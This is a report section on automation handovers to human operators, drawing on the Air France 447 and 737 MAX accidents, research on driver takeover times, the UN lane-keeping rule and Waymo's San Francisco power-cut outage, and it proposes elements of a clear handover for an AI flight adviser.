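On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. Everyone on board died less than four and a half minutes later. The timeline below comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator.

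| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. The aircraft rolls right. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up | A falling speed reading and two short stall warnings |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds | Messages about the automatic thrust and a change of flight-control mode |
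| 0:31 | The aircraft has lost about 50 knots and is still climbing | A correct speed on the left display, a wrong one on the standby display |
| 0:46 | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up | A continuous stall warning |
| About 1:00 | The aircraft nears its peak of about 38,000 feet | Three speed readings that agree, at 185 knots |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | Within seconds, no valid speeds and no stall warning |
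| About 2:12 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down | Valid speeds again, and the stall warning restarts |
| 4:12 | The aircraft is close to the sea | Ground-proximity warnings |
| 4:23 | The recordings stop | – |

When the autopilot disconnected, the pilot flying immediately said "I have the controls", and 11 seconds after the disconnection his colleague identified the central problem, the loss of airspeed readings. But neither of them connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, although all three pilots had practised that problem in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season.

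The messages showed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some flight-control protections, but not the cause or the checklist to use. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), BEA concluded that the crew could not use the succession of messages to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or find the right procedure. BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for such cases. The file on that recommendation was closed in 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate".

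The stall warning was even more confusing. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the measured speeds became invalid. By then the angle between the wings and the oncoming air had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was deep in a stall, so a crew could have wrongly taken the silence as a good sign. The warning started again when the pilot pushed the nose down, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall.

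The crew had only 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The pilot flying shortened that time by raising the nose from roughly 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, which slowed the aircraft. The left display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds, and all three speeds agreed within about a minute.

More time might not have saved the aircraft. The crew had over three and a half minutes between the continuous stall warning and the impact, but nobody diagnosed the stall. A successful handover requires time, but time alone is not enough if the pilot's idea of what is wrong never changes.

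A procedure existed, so the situation was not underspecified by the definition used here, but the crew could not identify it from the evidence. The understanding stage would probably take even longer for a fault that has no procedure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to recognise and stop the unwanted movement if the sensor was wrong, but the cockpit gave no alert that they needed to take over.

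Boeing expected pilots to respond quickly to the failure. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. ThePrint divides this into one second to recognise the failure and three to react, which probably explains why the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives three seconds. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says this expectation was one reason Boeing classed the failure as only "major", and so did not have to analyse it as rigorously as a "hazardous" one.

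Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within 4 seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to one, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew managed to stop MCAS, but ThePrint reports that it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, 55 times as long as assumed.

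The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time until the last few. Each correction was right in the moment, but it interrupted their diagnosis. They did not identify the cause, and all 189 people on board died.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the data are consistent with the switches being back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died. An action that would have restored the aircraft at the start may not be enough if the crew takes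 it late.

The false sensor reading also produced other symptoms. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the captain's and first officer's sides. Each symptom had its own possible explanation or checklist. Boeing's simulator tests included none of them, because its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done without reproducing the sensor fault. The tests therefore covered only how pilots respond to a single clear symptom. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the crew.

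The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly. It also wanted regulators to have validated methods for checking such assumptions, and called for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur at once.

The safety case for an AI adviser makes the same assumption if it relies on the captain to notice a bad ranking. Somebody needs to test whether captains notice one when the dead electrical bus, the intermittent brake message and the smell are all present, because most captains would probably notice a single wrong ranking in a quiet simulator.

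### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have timed many more handovers in cars than in aircraft. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour when nothing was urgent. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 when they had been reading.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. With less warning, drivers reacted sooner, but their responses were generally worse.

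These studies mostly record when the driver takes hold of the car, which may be well before the driver understands the traffic. The crew of Air France 447 took the controls quickly but did not understand what was happening to the aircraft. Pilots are also far better trained than ordinary drivers and usually have more time, but their problems take longer to diagnose. The road figures are therefore useful mainly for showing how widely takeover times vary, and so the risk of designing around an average.

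The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, allows for drivers who are slow to respond. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin to stop on its own. In a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

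When a car can foresee a limit, such as the end of a motorway, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop before reaching that limit. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about another 160 metres to stop, so the demand must come at least 520 metres before the limit.

Ten seconds would be too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study, but the rule does not rely on every driver taking over in time. The car keeps steering during the transition and can then take a safe action if the driver has not taken over. On Air France 447, the automation stopped controlling the aircraft at the moment it raised the alarm.

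### The San Francisco power cut

A driverless car that stops needs someone to get it moving again, and one person may be responsible for many cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out that day, but that some requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go.

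Waymo (2026) says in its filing to the California regulator that some traffic lights were out from about noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and remote staff fell behind. Some cars waited at the junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area. The count includes cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as by dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the number of remaining stops. It also reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters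 on their way to two fires.

The phone line for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Such a failure could happen when each remote agent covers many cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

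Suppose that each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time. On average, 30 cars would need help at once, and if their needs were independent, the standard deviation would be about 5, so 70 agents would be more than enough. If a power cut then made 800 of the cars need an agent 10% of the time, those cars would need 80 agents and the other 2,200 would need 22, for a total of 102 requests to 70 agents. The percentages are invented, but they show how a backup that has enough agents on ordinary days can fail within an hour.

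Delays can also cause further delays. According to a post by Stanford CIS, the university's centre on internet law, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Treating each car's request separately makes that difficult.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer of them. This is sensible because it gives every car information that a single car lacks, but it addresses an event that has already happened. The Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Koopman wants operators to prove they could handle an earthquake, while Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants them to have backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure.

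If remote supervisors on the ground each looked after several aircraft, interference with satellite navigation could leave all of those aircraft needing help within a minute. The operator would have to keep enough supervisors on duty to handle that peak, or design the aircraft to need less help when a problem affects them all at once.

The same two pilots are the backup for the autopilot, the automatic thrust and part of the flight-control protection. On Air France 447, a single fault handed all of these back to the crew within seconds. An AI adviser that withdrew its advice at that moment would give the pilots one more task to take over.

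### What a clear handover needs

A handover would be easier with early warning, a stable aircraft, a summary of what is known and unknown, explicit acceptance by the pilot, and a fallback if nobody responds. The table compares the two accident cases with the UN rule for cars.

| Element | Air France 447 | 737 MAX accidents | UN lane-keeping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | None before the disconnection | None before the nose went down | Normally at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop |
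| Stable vehicle | Rolling to the right | Nose pushed down repeatedly | Car keeps driving in its lane |
| Known and unknown | Separate messages about consequences | Conflicting alerts, none of which named MCAS | A demand to take over |
| Acceptance | Spoken at first, later changes silent | None | Driver deliberately takes the controls |
| Fallback | None | None | Car slows down and stops |

**Early warning** has the most experimental support, though most of it comes from driving simulators. The diversion experiment described earlier adds some indirect support from aviation, since pilots who had kept track of the airports throughout the flight tended to decide faster after an engine failure. Early warning is possible only when the system can detect that it is approaching its limit. A sudden fault such as blocked probes allows no warning, so the pilot must be given time to take over in some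 other way.

Automation can give the pilot time to take over by keeping the aircraft stable. In the Air France case, holding the wings level and keeping the last reliable pitch and thrust for a minute would probably have been enough to last until the airspeed readings agreed again. Engineers would have to show that this is safe in turbulence and when other faults are present. The safety trips on the X-62A test jet already work in a similar way, but its pilots were expecting to take over and the jet was working properly.

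The handover summary should be short enough to take in at a glance. For Air France 447 it might have read: "Airspeed unreliable. Pitch and thrust readings valid. Cause not confirmed. Hold pitch and thrust." It should state what is unknown to discourage the crew from building on a guess. A language model could write such a summary for a combination of faults that no designer had foreseen, but the summary could be wrong, and the crew would have no time to check it. Fixed wording for known faults seems safer, with generated text kept for later. BEA and the NTSB have both asked for better diagnostic information, but there seems to be no published trial of such a summary with airline crews facing an unfamiliar fault.

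Pilots need a summary when a system hands back a decision, just as they do when it hands back the controls. If the diversion adviser in the smoke emergency withdraws its ranking after the second fault and leaves a blank screen, the crew may have to restart their search. If it leaves the raw data on display, with a note that it can't determine whether the anti-skid works, the captain can start weighing the risks immediately.

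Pilots already accept control explicitly by saying aloud who has it. On Air France 447, however, the copilots took control from each other without saying so 92 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Even an immediate and correct callout, like the first one on that flight, does not prove that the pilot has understood the situation. Having the pilot repeat the main point of the summary ("speeds unreliable, holding pitch and thrust") would be a better check and would take a couple of seconds. This proposal is untested, and pilots should not have to recite anything when the ground is close.

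The fallback has been used the most in service. Cars can stop, fighters can pull up, and Garmin's system has landed one aircraft in a real emergency. But engineers usually test a fallback on one vehicle at a time, which would not reveal a traffic jam like the one the waiting Waymo cars helped cause.
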